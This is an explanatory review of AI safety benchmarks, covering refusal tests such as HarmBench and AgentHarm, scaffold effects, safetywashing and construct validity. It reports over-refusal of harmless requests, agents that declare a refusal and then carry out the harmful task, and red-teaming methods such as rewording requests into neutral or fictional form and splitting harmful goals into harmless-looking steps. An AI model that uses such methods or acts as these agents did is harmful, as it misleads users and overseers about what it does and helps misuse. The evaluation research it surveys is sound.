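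*Safety Under Scaffolding* compares keyword scoring with a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on five exploratory findings. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. The measured rate at which sub-calls leaked information was 39.3% with keywords and 4.4% with the judge. DeepSeek's score on one measure of borderline requests fell by 14.2 points with keywords but rose by 3.6 with the judge. Keyword scoring also showed a 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement, which disappeared with the judge. The fifth finding, that map-reduce reduced over-refusal, was about the same with both methods (15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge). A second judge, Opus 4.6, agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 94.7% of the answers in a check sample, but no human raters rescored the answers blind to the setup.

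Multiple-choice scoring can also go wrong. In a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks, the program that extracted answers counted the pronoun "I" at the start of a long reply as an answer letter. This error created most of an apparent 48-point gap between a framework that usually returned a single letter and one that wrote paragraphs. The gap shrank to 15 points after Gringras fixed the program. The main study didn't have this bug because its program accepted only letters that were among the options.

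Some replies contain no readable answer, and the researcher has to decide how to count them. Under map-reduce, this happened in 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice replies. Its safety score fell by 14.7 points if those replies counted as unsafe and by 10.7 if they were excluded. Both figures are useful because an unreadable reply fails the user but isn't biased or untruthful.

### Can one number rank the models?

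Developers and journalists often want a single safety score for each model, but averaging the four benchmarks would give a good one only if models that did well on some benchmarks also tended to do well on the others. GPT-5.2, for example, was the second least sycophantic of five models in the direct setup, but it declined 57.1% of the harmless requests.

Gringras measured this with a generalizability coefficient, G. A value of 1 means that another set of similar benchmarks would rank the models in the same way, and 0 means that the ranking says nothing about how they would do on other benchmarks. In its simplest form, with k benchmarks,

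G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × benchmark) / k)

V(model) is the variance in how safe the models are overall, and V(model × benchmark) is the variance in strengths and weaknesses that appear only on particular benchmarks. Adding benchmarks raises G because those strengths and weaknesses tend to average out.

The estimate of G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. If the simple formula applied exactly, 0.251 would mean that the benchmark-specific variance was about twelve times the overall variance, and reaching a G of 0.8 would take nearly fifty such benchmarks. But the interval is so wide that the average could be worthless or quite reliable. The March version estimated G at exactly zero, and the blog post called separate reporting "a mathematical necessity". The revised figure supports the weaker claim that four benchmarks and six models are too few to show that a single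 score can be trusted.

Even a score from one benchmark can combine results that a developer would want to see separately. On the refusal prompts, map-reduce raised the pooled score by 8.4 points. Part of this was a real improvement, as GPT-5.2 declined 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%. But Llama also declined fewer harmful requests, down from 94.4% to 83.2%. Since 375 of the 500 prompts are harmless, a model that answered every request would score 75%, slightly above the models' average of 74.5% in the direct setup.

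### How far the results reach

The scaffolds were deliberately simple. The ReAct loop had no access to the web, outside files or other services, so its near-zero average effect doesn't show that a full agent would be as safe as its base model. The map-reduce result may be specific to one design. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items, Gringras's version lost 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lost 4. The workers in the LangChain version received the original question as well as their own part of it.

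Most real users don't ask multiple-choice questions, so a scaffold would rarely drop their answer options. It could drop other things when it rewrites or shortens its input, as Summer Yue's agent apparently lost the instruction not to act. In Gringras's traces, keywords from the system prompt reached every worker, though this doesn't show that the workers followed the instructions. Developers could trace their own scaffolds the same way to check whether each safety instruction reaches the model call it applies to.

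The study also had no attacker, and the models only had to write answers. In Bisconti and colleagues' terms, it measured harmful text rather than harmful operation. A scaffold could pass the 2-point test on these questions and still delete a user's files or follow a prompt injection.

Gringras built the test pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so the prompts and the rules for extracting answers might suit Opus better than the other models. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy items. Leaving Opus out reduced the map-reduce drop from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer statistically significant. The main result doesn't depend on Opus, which in fact lost 15.5 points under map-reduce, more than twice the average. Comparisons between Opus and the other models are less certain and would need to be replicated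 with a pipeline built using a different model.

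## HarmBench and AgentHarm: what a high refusal rate shows

Some of the questions in *Safety Under Scaffolding* came from refusal benchmarks. AdvBench and its successor HarmBench are among the most widely used, and AgentHarm extends the idea to agents. A low refusal rate on these tests is clear evidence of a problem, but a high one shows only that the model declines requests whose harmful purpose is obvious. That model may still help if someone rewords the request, and it may also refuse many harmless requests.

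### From AdvBench to HarmBench

AdvBench, released in 2023, has 520 short harmful requests. Early tests of this kind searched each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any reply without one as harmful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing only where the tester cuts off the reply could shift the attack success rate (ASR) in such tests by up to 30%, presumably because a model can start to comply and then refuse a few sentences later.

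Of HarmBench's 510 requests, 200 resemble those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background material and 110 come with an image. The background material makes a request more specific, so a search engine is less likely to answer it. One of the researchers used Google to try to answer 20 AdvBench requests and 20 HarmBench requests with background material, and succeeded with half of the AdvBench requests and none of the HarmBench ones. A model that refuses an AdvBench request may therefore be refusing to provide information that is easy to find online.

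HarmBench's ASR is again a plain average, this time of a classifier's verdicts on the first 512 tokens of each reply. For most requests, the classifier is a small language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result wouldn't work, for example because malicious code has a bug. This separates whether a model attempts a harmful request from whether it is able to carry it out.

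If the tester sends each request unchanged, the attack success rate (ASR) is roughly the share of requests the model doesn't refuse. But Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench mainly to compare attacks, and ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every attack had a low ASR on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. A HarmBench score therefore means little unless the tester names the attack. AgenticRed's evolved attacker, for example, eventually succeeded on every held-out HarmBench request it tried against GPT-5.1.

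Models now refuse nearly all the unchanged AdvBench requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested ten models and found an average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.9% on AdvBench and 10.6% on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Gemini 3 Pro had ASRs of 1.9% and 11.0%, and GLM 5.1 had 0.5% and 4.0%. The 2024 model GPT-4o did better than both, with 0% and 0.5%, so AdvBench in particular leaves almost no room to show improvement.

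AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates. After removing them, Golchin and Wetter had 207 of the 520 requests left. If the duplicates add no new information, the margin of error on an AdvBench score is about 1.6 times as wide as it would be with 520 distinct requests.

### Alarming words or harmful intent?

Many benchmark requests make their harmful purpose obvious, for instance by asking how to commit a crime "without getting caught". Real attackers have reason to avoid such language. Golchin and Wetter tested whether models were reacting to the alarming words or to the harm. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request in neutral language and move it from the real world to a fictional setting, while keeping its purpose. GPT-5.1 also judged the replies. A rewritten request counted as a successful attack only if the reply served the original harmful purpose and its details would be usable in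 the real world.

| Source of requests | Number | ASR, original (%) | ASR, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9 | 87.5 |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6 | 79.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5 | 88.1 |

When the rewriting model could revise its failed attempts, the ASR reached at least 90% on every model within a few rounds.

The original scores also poorly predicted which models would have the lowest ASR on the rewritten requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered none of the original AdvBench requests but had the highest ASR of the ten models on the rewritten ones (95.7%). On HarmBench, GPT-4o tied for the lowest ASR on the original requests but had the highest on the rewritten ones (89.0%). Across the ten models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.34 on AdvBench and −0.03 on HarmBench. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

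Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words cause most of the refusals. Their experiment can't establish this because it changed both the wording and the setting. Fictional settings are a common jailbreak, and Mao and colleagues found that attacks presented as fiction were among the harder to stop. A better test would include neutral wording in a real setting and alarming wording in a fictional one.

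Some of the rewritten requests may also have become less harmful, and the same model wrote them and judged the replies. On a sample of 100 replies, though, its safety verdicts matched the majority view of three human experts 90% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 82% of the time. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain a rise of 70 to 80 points. The results firmly support the narrower claim that a model can refuse nearly every request in a benchmark and still help with most of them in another form.

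*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) has a cleaner example of wording changing refusals, though its questions were harmless. The paper asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In a version about the model's own autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 89% of calls when the gamble came first and on 1% when the same options came in the opposite order.

### Refusing too much

HarmBench can't detect when a system scores well by refusing too much, as one of AgentBreeder's scaffolds did on another benchmark. XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras used, can detect excessive refusal because they include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

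Over-refusal can also make a change look like a safety improvement. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave agents AgentHarm tasks with and without a short introduction in which the user mentions an ordinary office job and a few hobbies. The introduction tended to lower scores on harmful tasks, but it also lowered scores on harmless ones, from 62.3% to 55.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 59.5% to 50.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the user also mentioned having a mental health condition, the harmless-task scores fell further, to 51.9% and 44.6%. Refusals of harmless tasks rose too. The effects of the mental health disclosure were modest, and not all of them held up after statistical correction. Someone who ran only the harmful tasks would have seen agents that appeared safer and missed the drop in performance on harmless tasks.

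### What counts as harm, and what counts as refusal

Judges can count a useless answer as harmful or treat a long refusal as partial help. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, addressed the first problem, which it called "empty jailbreaks". *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) cites StrongREJECT's finding that many jailbreaks also make the model less capable. An attack can therefore stop a model from refusing without getting anything useful out of it. Gringras's keyword scoring, which created or distorted several findings, is an example of the second problem.

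False alarms matter most when harm is rare. Let t be the true rate of harmful replies, s the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

t × s + (1 − t) × f

Suppose s is 95% and f is 4%. A model with a true rate of 1% would score 4.9%, and a model with a true rate of 3% would score 6.7%. The second model's true rate is three times as high, but its score is only about a third higher. Most of the ten models in Golchin and Wetter's test had AdvBench scores below 5%, where false alarms could easily account for the differences between them.

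Judges can also report similar overall rates of harm while disagreeing about individual replies. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of how agents decide to use tools, used models from three companies to score the same sample of replies. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash found overall harm rates of 78% and 79% but disagreed on about 10% of the replies. All three judges agreed on 87.2% of them. This agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because all three could make the same mistake.

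Sometimes the hard part is deciding what a refusal is. *FUSE* (2026), a test of dangerous capabilities, calculates expected harm as

EH = (1 − R) × H

where R is the refusal rate and H is the average severity of the replies that the model does give, on a scale up to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 had an R of 23.0%, but only 3.5% of its replies were refusals in words. The other 19.5% were empty or invalid. Counting those as refusals gives an expected harm of 58.3, the lowest of any model tested. Counting only the refusals in words raises it to 73.0, above GPT-5.5's 66.3. An empty reply helps no one, but if it comes from a technical fault, the user may get a harmful answer by asking again.

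### Training on the test

Developers could raise a refusal score by training a model on the benchmark's requests. The requests in AdvBench and much of HarmBench are public, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that anyone has done this. Golchin and Wetter suspect that developers' training and internal tests rely on the same kinds of alarming phrase. Their results are consistent with this, but a model could also have learned to refuse such phrases from different examples.

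Direct evidence that a model was tuned to a benchmark would be benchmark requests in its training data, or much better scores on public requests than on equally difficult private ones. HarmBench sets aside 100 requests for development and forbids tuning on the other 410, but it relies on developers to follow that rule. AgentHarm keeps 132 of its 440 tasks private and runs them only where the model's developer can't record them.

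A developer can get a low harm score on AgentHarm by training the model to refuse the public tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that memorising these tasks would bring little benefit, because the scoring involves more than matching an answer, but their argument applies to someone who wants an agent to complete the harmful tasks. Comparing refusal rates on the public and private tasks could reveal such training.

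### How AgentHarm scores an agent

AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful job for a malicious user. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 tasks by hand, in 11 categories such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task has four versions, which differ in how much detail they give and whether they include a hint about the first tool to use. Each task requires two to eight tools, all simulated by simple programs.

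In one task, the user asks the agent to find a seller of forged passports and email an order. A program checks whether the agent used all the necessary tools, used them in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. If the four checks count equally, an agent that gets everything right except the address scores 75%. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, in this case reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

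The harm score is the average over all tasks. It can be split into

harm score = (1 − r) × h₁ + r × h₀

where r is the refusal rate, h₁ is the average score when the agent doesn't refuse, and h₀ is the average when it does. If a refusal always prevented harm, h₀ would be zero. Claude 3 Opus refused 85.2% of the public tasks, scored 72.2% on the rest and had a harm score of 14.4%. The tasks it didn't refuse account for 0.148 × 72.2 = 10.7 points. The other 3.7 points, about a quarter of its harm score, must have come from runs that the judge marked as refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that agents sometimes refuse only after using several tools.

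In the 2024 tests without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%, while GPT-4o scored 48.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.5%. A general-purpose jailbreak template raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 68.7%. On the tasks it no longer refused, it scored 81.9%, about the same as on the harmless tasks (82.0%), so the jailbreak had not made it less capable.

As in AgentDojo, a low score can also reflect a lack of skill. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused slightly fewer tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its harm score was about half as high (7.4% compared with 15.7%). It also did much worse on the harmless tasks.

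### Models that refuse in chat and comply as agents

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 harmful requests in two forms, one for a chatbot and one for an agent that controls a web browser. The chat version might ask for a deceptive email, and the browser version would ask the agent to write it in a mail program. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The change was much smaller for some other models. Claude 3 Opus attempted 11% as a browser agent, and Llama 3.1 attempted 10%.

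Kumar and colleagues tested two possible explanations for GPT-4o's jump by putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests and, separately, giving the chatbot dummy tools. Neither change came close to reproducing the jump. The researchers suggest that developers had trained the models to refuse in chat but not in agent settings. But the browser requests contained extra details, so the setting was not the only difference. Manual checks showed that the judge had made mistakes in both directions, but the researchers thought there were too few to change the main result.

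Andriushchenko and colleagues found a smaller gap. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of requests in chat and 50.0% of similar ones as an agent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%. With the jailbreak template, Claude 3 Haiku refused more often as an agent than in chat. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes other studies that found agents less likely to refuse, including one in which a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks that the same model always refused in chat. The gap is well established for models from 2024, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

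Some newer models refuse most harmful agent tasks, while others still complete many of them. Yildirim ran 176 AgentHarm tasks, without the personal introduction, on models from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest reported harm score, 5.5%. The table gives the scores of six other models.

| Model | Harm score, direct request (%) | Harm score, with jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.1 | 23.7 |
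| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 38.9 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8 | 55.9 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were level on direct requests, but the jailbreak more than doubled GPT-5.2's score and lowered Haiku's. These results show how readily agents do harm, but Yildirim didn't test the same requests in chat, so we can't tell whether the gap between agents and chat has closed.

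*SEAM* (2026) tested still newer models as agents that operate a computer through its screen. GPT-6.1 Sol, set to reason at length, took the harmful action in only 0.2% of the risky runs, but it reached the step limit in 94.7% of them, usually after cycling between the same few pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had a more convincing result, with no harmful actions and only 0.4% of runs unfinished.

An agent can explicitly refuse a request and still do something harmful. Kumar and colleagues found agents that apologised, declined and then carried on with the task. In one of DTap's tests, Chen and colleagues saw an agent running GPT-5.1 post a spam review and then write that it could not help with spam.

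### Running the code and using the agent's own tools

A coding agent does harm when its code runs, so testers need to check what the code did. Microsoft Research's *RedCodeAgent* is an automated attacker that does this in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no damage. If the goal is to delete a protected file, RedCodeAgent checks whether the file is still there. It keeps a record of earlier successful attacks, chooses from several attack tools, and tries again after a failure.

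RedCodeAgent succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the same requests sent unchanged. Four older jailbreak methods did no better than the unchanged requests, succeeding between 29.3% and 54.7% of the time. Microsoft Research suggests this is probably because these methods try to stop the agent from refusing but don't ensure that the resulting code does what the attacker wants. A test that counted only refusals could therefore rate them as stronger attacks than they are. RedCodeAgent's lead is harder to interpret because, unlike a fixed request, it could learn from failed attempts.

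AgentHarm's scoring depends on its own simulated tools, so it can't test a company's agent with the tools it actually uses. An agent might refuse every AgentHarm task and still misuse the company's payroll system. *Agent vs. Agent* (Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes any set of tools and generates harmful tasks for them, along with code to score the results. A second program attacks the agent and revises its prompts after each failure.

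The red-teaming tests used 71 generated tasks and 44 from AgentHarm. The attacks succeeded up to 86% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On o4-mini, revising the prompts raised the success rate by up to 162% in relative terms, so the starting rate can't have been above about 38%. The successful attacks split a harmful goal into steps that looked harmless on their own, which a benchmark of single, openly malicious requests would not test.

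### When the higher score belongs to the worse system

Suppose a developer tests two invented systems on 100 requests of each kind:

| Requests refused (of 100) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in plain words | 98 | 92 |
| Harmful, reworded | 20 | 75 |
| Harmless | 30 | 4 |

A refusal benchmark would normally include only the first row, so System A would win by 98% to 92%.

Now suppose that each system receives 1,000 requests from real users, of which 960 are harmless, 10 are harmful and plainly worded, and 30 are harmful and reworded. The expected number of harmful requests that each system helps with is

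A: 10 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.80 = 24.2
B: 10 × 0.08 + 30 × 0.25 = 8.3

System A helps with nearly three times as many harmful requests as System B. It also refuses 288 harmless ones, compared with about 38 for System B.

System A would help with less harm only if fewer than about 10% of harmful requests were reworded. That could be true of careless users but is unlikely for determined attackers, who can keep rewording a request until it works. Even below that 10% threshold, System A would refuse far more harmless requests.

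### Why keep refusal benchmarks

Refusal benchmarks are cheap enough for developers to repeat after every change to a model or its scaffold. In September 2024, running AgentHarm's public test set on GPT-4o took about ten minutes and cost between $1 and $4, plus up to $0.50 for the judge. Even a small change can affect the results. In AgentHarm, adding a short instruction to refuse malicious requests lowered GPT-4o's harm score from 48.4% to 16.6%, but the jailbreak template still worked on Mistral Large 2 with that instruction in place.

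A fixed set of requests also allows comparisons that separate studies can't provide. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist GCG, an automated attack that adds optimised text to a prompt. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. They also ran other attacks on the same requests and found that the protection was weaker against those unlike GCG.

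The most practical use of a refusal rate is catching regressions, unintended losses between versions. If a model refused 98% of HarmBench's 200 standard requests last month and refuses 90% today under the same conditions, it now refuses 16 fewer harmful requests, and the developer should find out why. This comparison works even if the benchmark is too easy to rank the best models.

A change in a model's refusal rate isn't necessarily a change in its safety. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave fewer default refusals than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model gave more. The study's harm scale put refusals in the safest category, so a model could score as less safe just by refusing less. To find out whether a model has become more helpful or more dangerous, the developer has to run harmless requests alongside the harmful ones and read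 the new answers.

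## Safetywashing: safety scores that rise with general capability

A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable. For instance, if a test counts wrong answers as unsafe, a model that knows more will score better even if its developer did nothing to make it safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely followed general capability in open models available by 2024. It defines "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as safety gains. Studies of newer models support the paper's warning for some benchmarks, but also show that the correlations depend on which models researchers include and how they score the test.

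### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues began with a table that had one row for each of 26 chat models and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense. Their method has three steps:

1. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
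2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. A model's value on this sum is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, and calculate the rank correlation.

With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation (when there are no ties) is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

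A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means they are reversed. For all the safety scores, higher means safer.

Here is an example with five invented models and only two capability tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 20 | −0.5 | 45 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 0.0 | 40 | 90 |
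| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2.0 | 75 | 70 |

Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean on both capability tests. With two positively correlated tests, the first principal component gives each a weight of 0.71, so A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41) + 0.71 × (−1.41) = −2.0. The component captures 85% of the variation in the two tests. In the real data, the first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation in twelve tests.

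The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of B and C, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9. For jailbreak resistance, Σd² = 26 and ρ = −0.3.

### Which safety tests followed capability

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
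|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear passages | Finding the answer despite a stereotype | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with GCG | Resisting optimised jailbreak text | −0.28 |
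| HarmBench with human jailbreaks | Resisting templates written by people | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous passages | Not relying on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with Tree of Attacks | Resisting jailbreaks written by a model | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

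Most of the benchmarks at the top resemble exams. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Scores on the three jailbreak tests correlated negatively with capability, so the more capable models tended to be slightly easier to jailbreak. The evidence is weak, though, because with 26 models a correlation has to be about 0.39 from zero to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the one for Tree of Attacks is. Several of the models also come from the same families, which makes the effective sample smaller.

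Two measures of the same property can give very different results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right a share a of the time, Ren and colleagues' breakdown of the score becomes

(a − c)² + a × (1 − a)

The first term measures calibration, while the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another always states 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Across the chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that leaves out the second term.

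### What a correlation can and can't prove

According to the safetywashing argument, a developer can raise a safety score that correlates with capability by training a larger model on more data, then announce the result as safety progress. TruthfulQA scores, for instance, correlated at 0.83 with estimated training compute. In the invented example, a straight line fitted to the truthfulness scores rises by 11.5 points for each unit of capability. On that line, a new model with a capability score of 3.0 would score about 84 on truthfulness, which would be a record but no higher than expected for its capability.

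Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and that developers claim safety progress only when safety improves more than capability would predict. This would make it harder to present ordinary scaling as safety work.

However, a property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capability. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicines is safer for its users, whatever made it more accurate. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't. This advice is reasonable if the trend continues.

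A correlation across models also can't show that capability caused the improvement. Developers with large budgets may spend more on both capability and safety training, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing one model before and after safety training would help separate the two explanations. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the value of holding the model fixed, but doubt that developers would keep to that norm once a benchmark became popular.

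A low correlation is even less informative, since a benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation near zero. For example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agent runs and labels each one safe or unsafe. Across 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, R-Judge's official score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe runs that the model labels safe, had a correlation of only 0.16. But a model could get a perfect specificity score by labelling every run safe, so choosing the metric with the lowest correlation would reward a judge that never catches an unsafe run.

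F1 has the opposite flaw. If a share π of the runs are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With R-Judge's π of 52.7%, this is 0.69, which beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

Strong negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model looks safer when it answers fewer correctly. Less capable models therefore look safer, which almost guarantees a negative correlation. Refusing to answer also makes a model look safer. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 WMDP questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted its 666 refusals as wrong answers. The resulting score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that lacks the knowledge, although a jailbreak could unlock the knowledge only in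 the first.

### Newer models and agents

Wang and colleagues also correlated capability with several kinds of behaviour. They first used 20 or 21 models from 2024 and 2025, then added newer ones to reach 40 or 41. They measured capability by averaging each model's standardised MMLU and GPQA scores.

| Behaviour | First set of models | Expanded set |
|---|---|---|
| Completing simulated retail tasks | 0.60 | not repeated |
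| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance was negative in Ren and colleagues' open models, near zero in Wang and colleagues' first set and positive in their expanded set. The two studies used different requests and jailbreaks, and the change between Wang and colleagues' two sets could be due to chance. Neither study establishes whether more capable models are generally harder to jailbreak.

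Plain refusal tests are also inconclusive. On openly harmful requests from XSTest, the correlation between capability and refusal was −0.32, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few models. Every model refused at least 83% of these requests, so refusal rates varied little between models.

The developer seems to matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini had similar capability scores, but DeepSeek-V3 avoided blackmail and leaks in 19% of its decisions and o3-mini in 99%. Jailbreak resistance rose with capability among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen, but fell among those from Meta, Google and Mistral. Each developer had only four to eight models, so the individual trends are uncertain.

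Wang and colleagues' early results show how a small sample can mislead. With seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in magnitude.

Capability can also affect a safety score through invalid output. On InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection, Llama 3.1 8B produced valid output in only 116 of 300 cases. Its safety score was 31.9% if the invalid cases were left out, 73.7% if they counted as safe and 12.3% if they counted as successful attacks. More capable models tended to produce more valid output, so how invalid cases are counted can change the correlation between safety and capability.

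### Does the test measure what its name says?

These are all problems of construct validity. Social scientists have two standard checks for it: tests of the same concept should rank people, or here models, in a similar order (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity).

Desai and colleagues applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, the newest from 2026. They dropped eight benchmarks because the top models scored too close together or the results depended on output format. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", agreed with one another much less than capability benchmarks with the same label did. The gap in average correlation was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones. A model may therefore score well on one bias test and badly on another. Both tests may still be sound,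 because a model can show one form of bias without showing another.

Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour followed capability slightly more closely than they followed scores on other kinds of safety benchmark. The average difference was only 0.04 (0.06 for the later models), so this is fairly weak support for Ren and colleagues' result.

The evidence on BBQ is clearer. Its accuracy score tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). When the passage doesn't contain the answer, a model might pick a person because of a stereotype or because it reasoned poorly, so a higher score could reflect better reasoning without any reduction in bias. OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless used BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

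Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal passed the discriminant check because they clearly measured different things. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal. The correlation was −0.42 overall, −0.51 for the older models and −0.30 for the newer ones. Newer models may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but Desai and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between the older and newer models' correlations could be due to chance.

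As in Gringras's study, question format affected the results. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. Overall, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did.

### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 210 benchmarks with standard practice in safety engineering and concludes that the benchmarks do not adequately support claims that a system is safe to deploy.

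| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Covers only known risks, with predefined tests | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, not longer interactions | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions on an established framework or standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
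| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative. Some of these features are also useful. Fixed test data, for example, helps catch regressions. The more serious gap is that only 33 benchmarks were designed to find new forms of anticipated risks, and only two to find entirely unforeseen risks.

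To improve coverage, Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators state what their tests leave out, and that developers use automated red-teaming and outside contributors to find new failures. They also want safety tests to cover well-known machine-learning problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar inputs and test questions that leak into training data.

On probability, they warn against treating a failure rate on chosen prompts as the chance of harm in real use. They suggest weighting it by how common such requests are:

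estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of messages. Multiplying each topic's share of messages by the share of requests not refused gives about 1 unrefused message per 100,000 for self-harm and 900 for sexual content. Yu and colleagues published figures of 120 for sexual content and 1,150 for violence, but the same calculation gives about 150 for violence. Correcting these errors makes sexual content, rather than violence, the most frequent category of unrefused messages.

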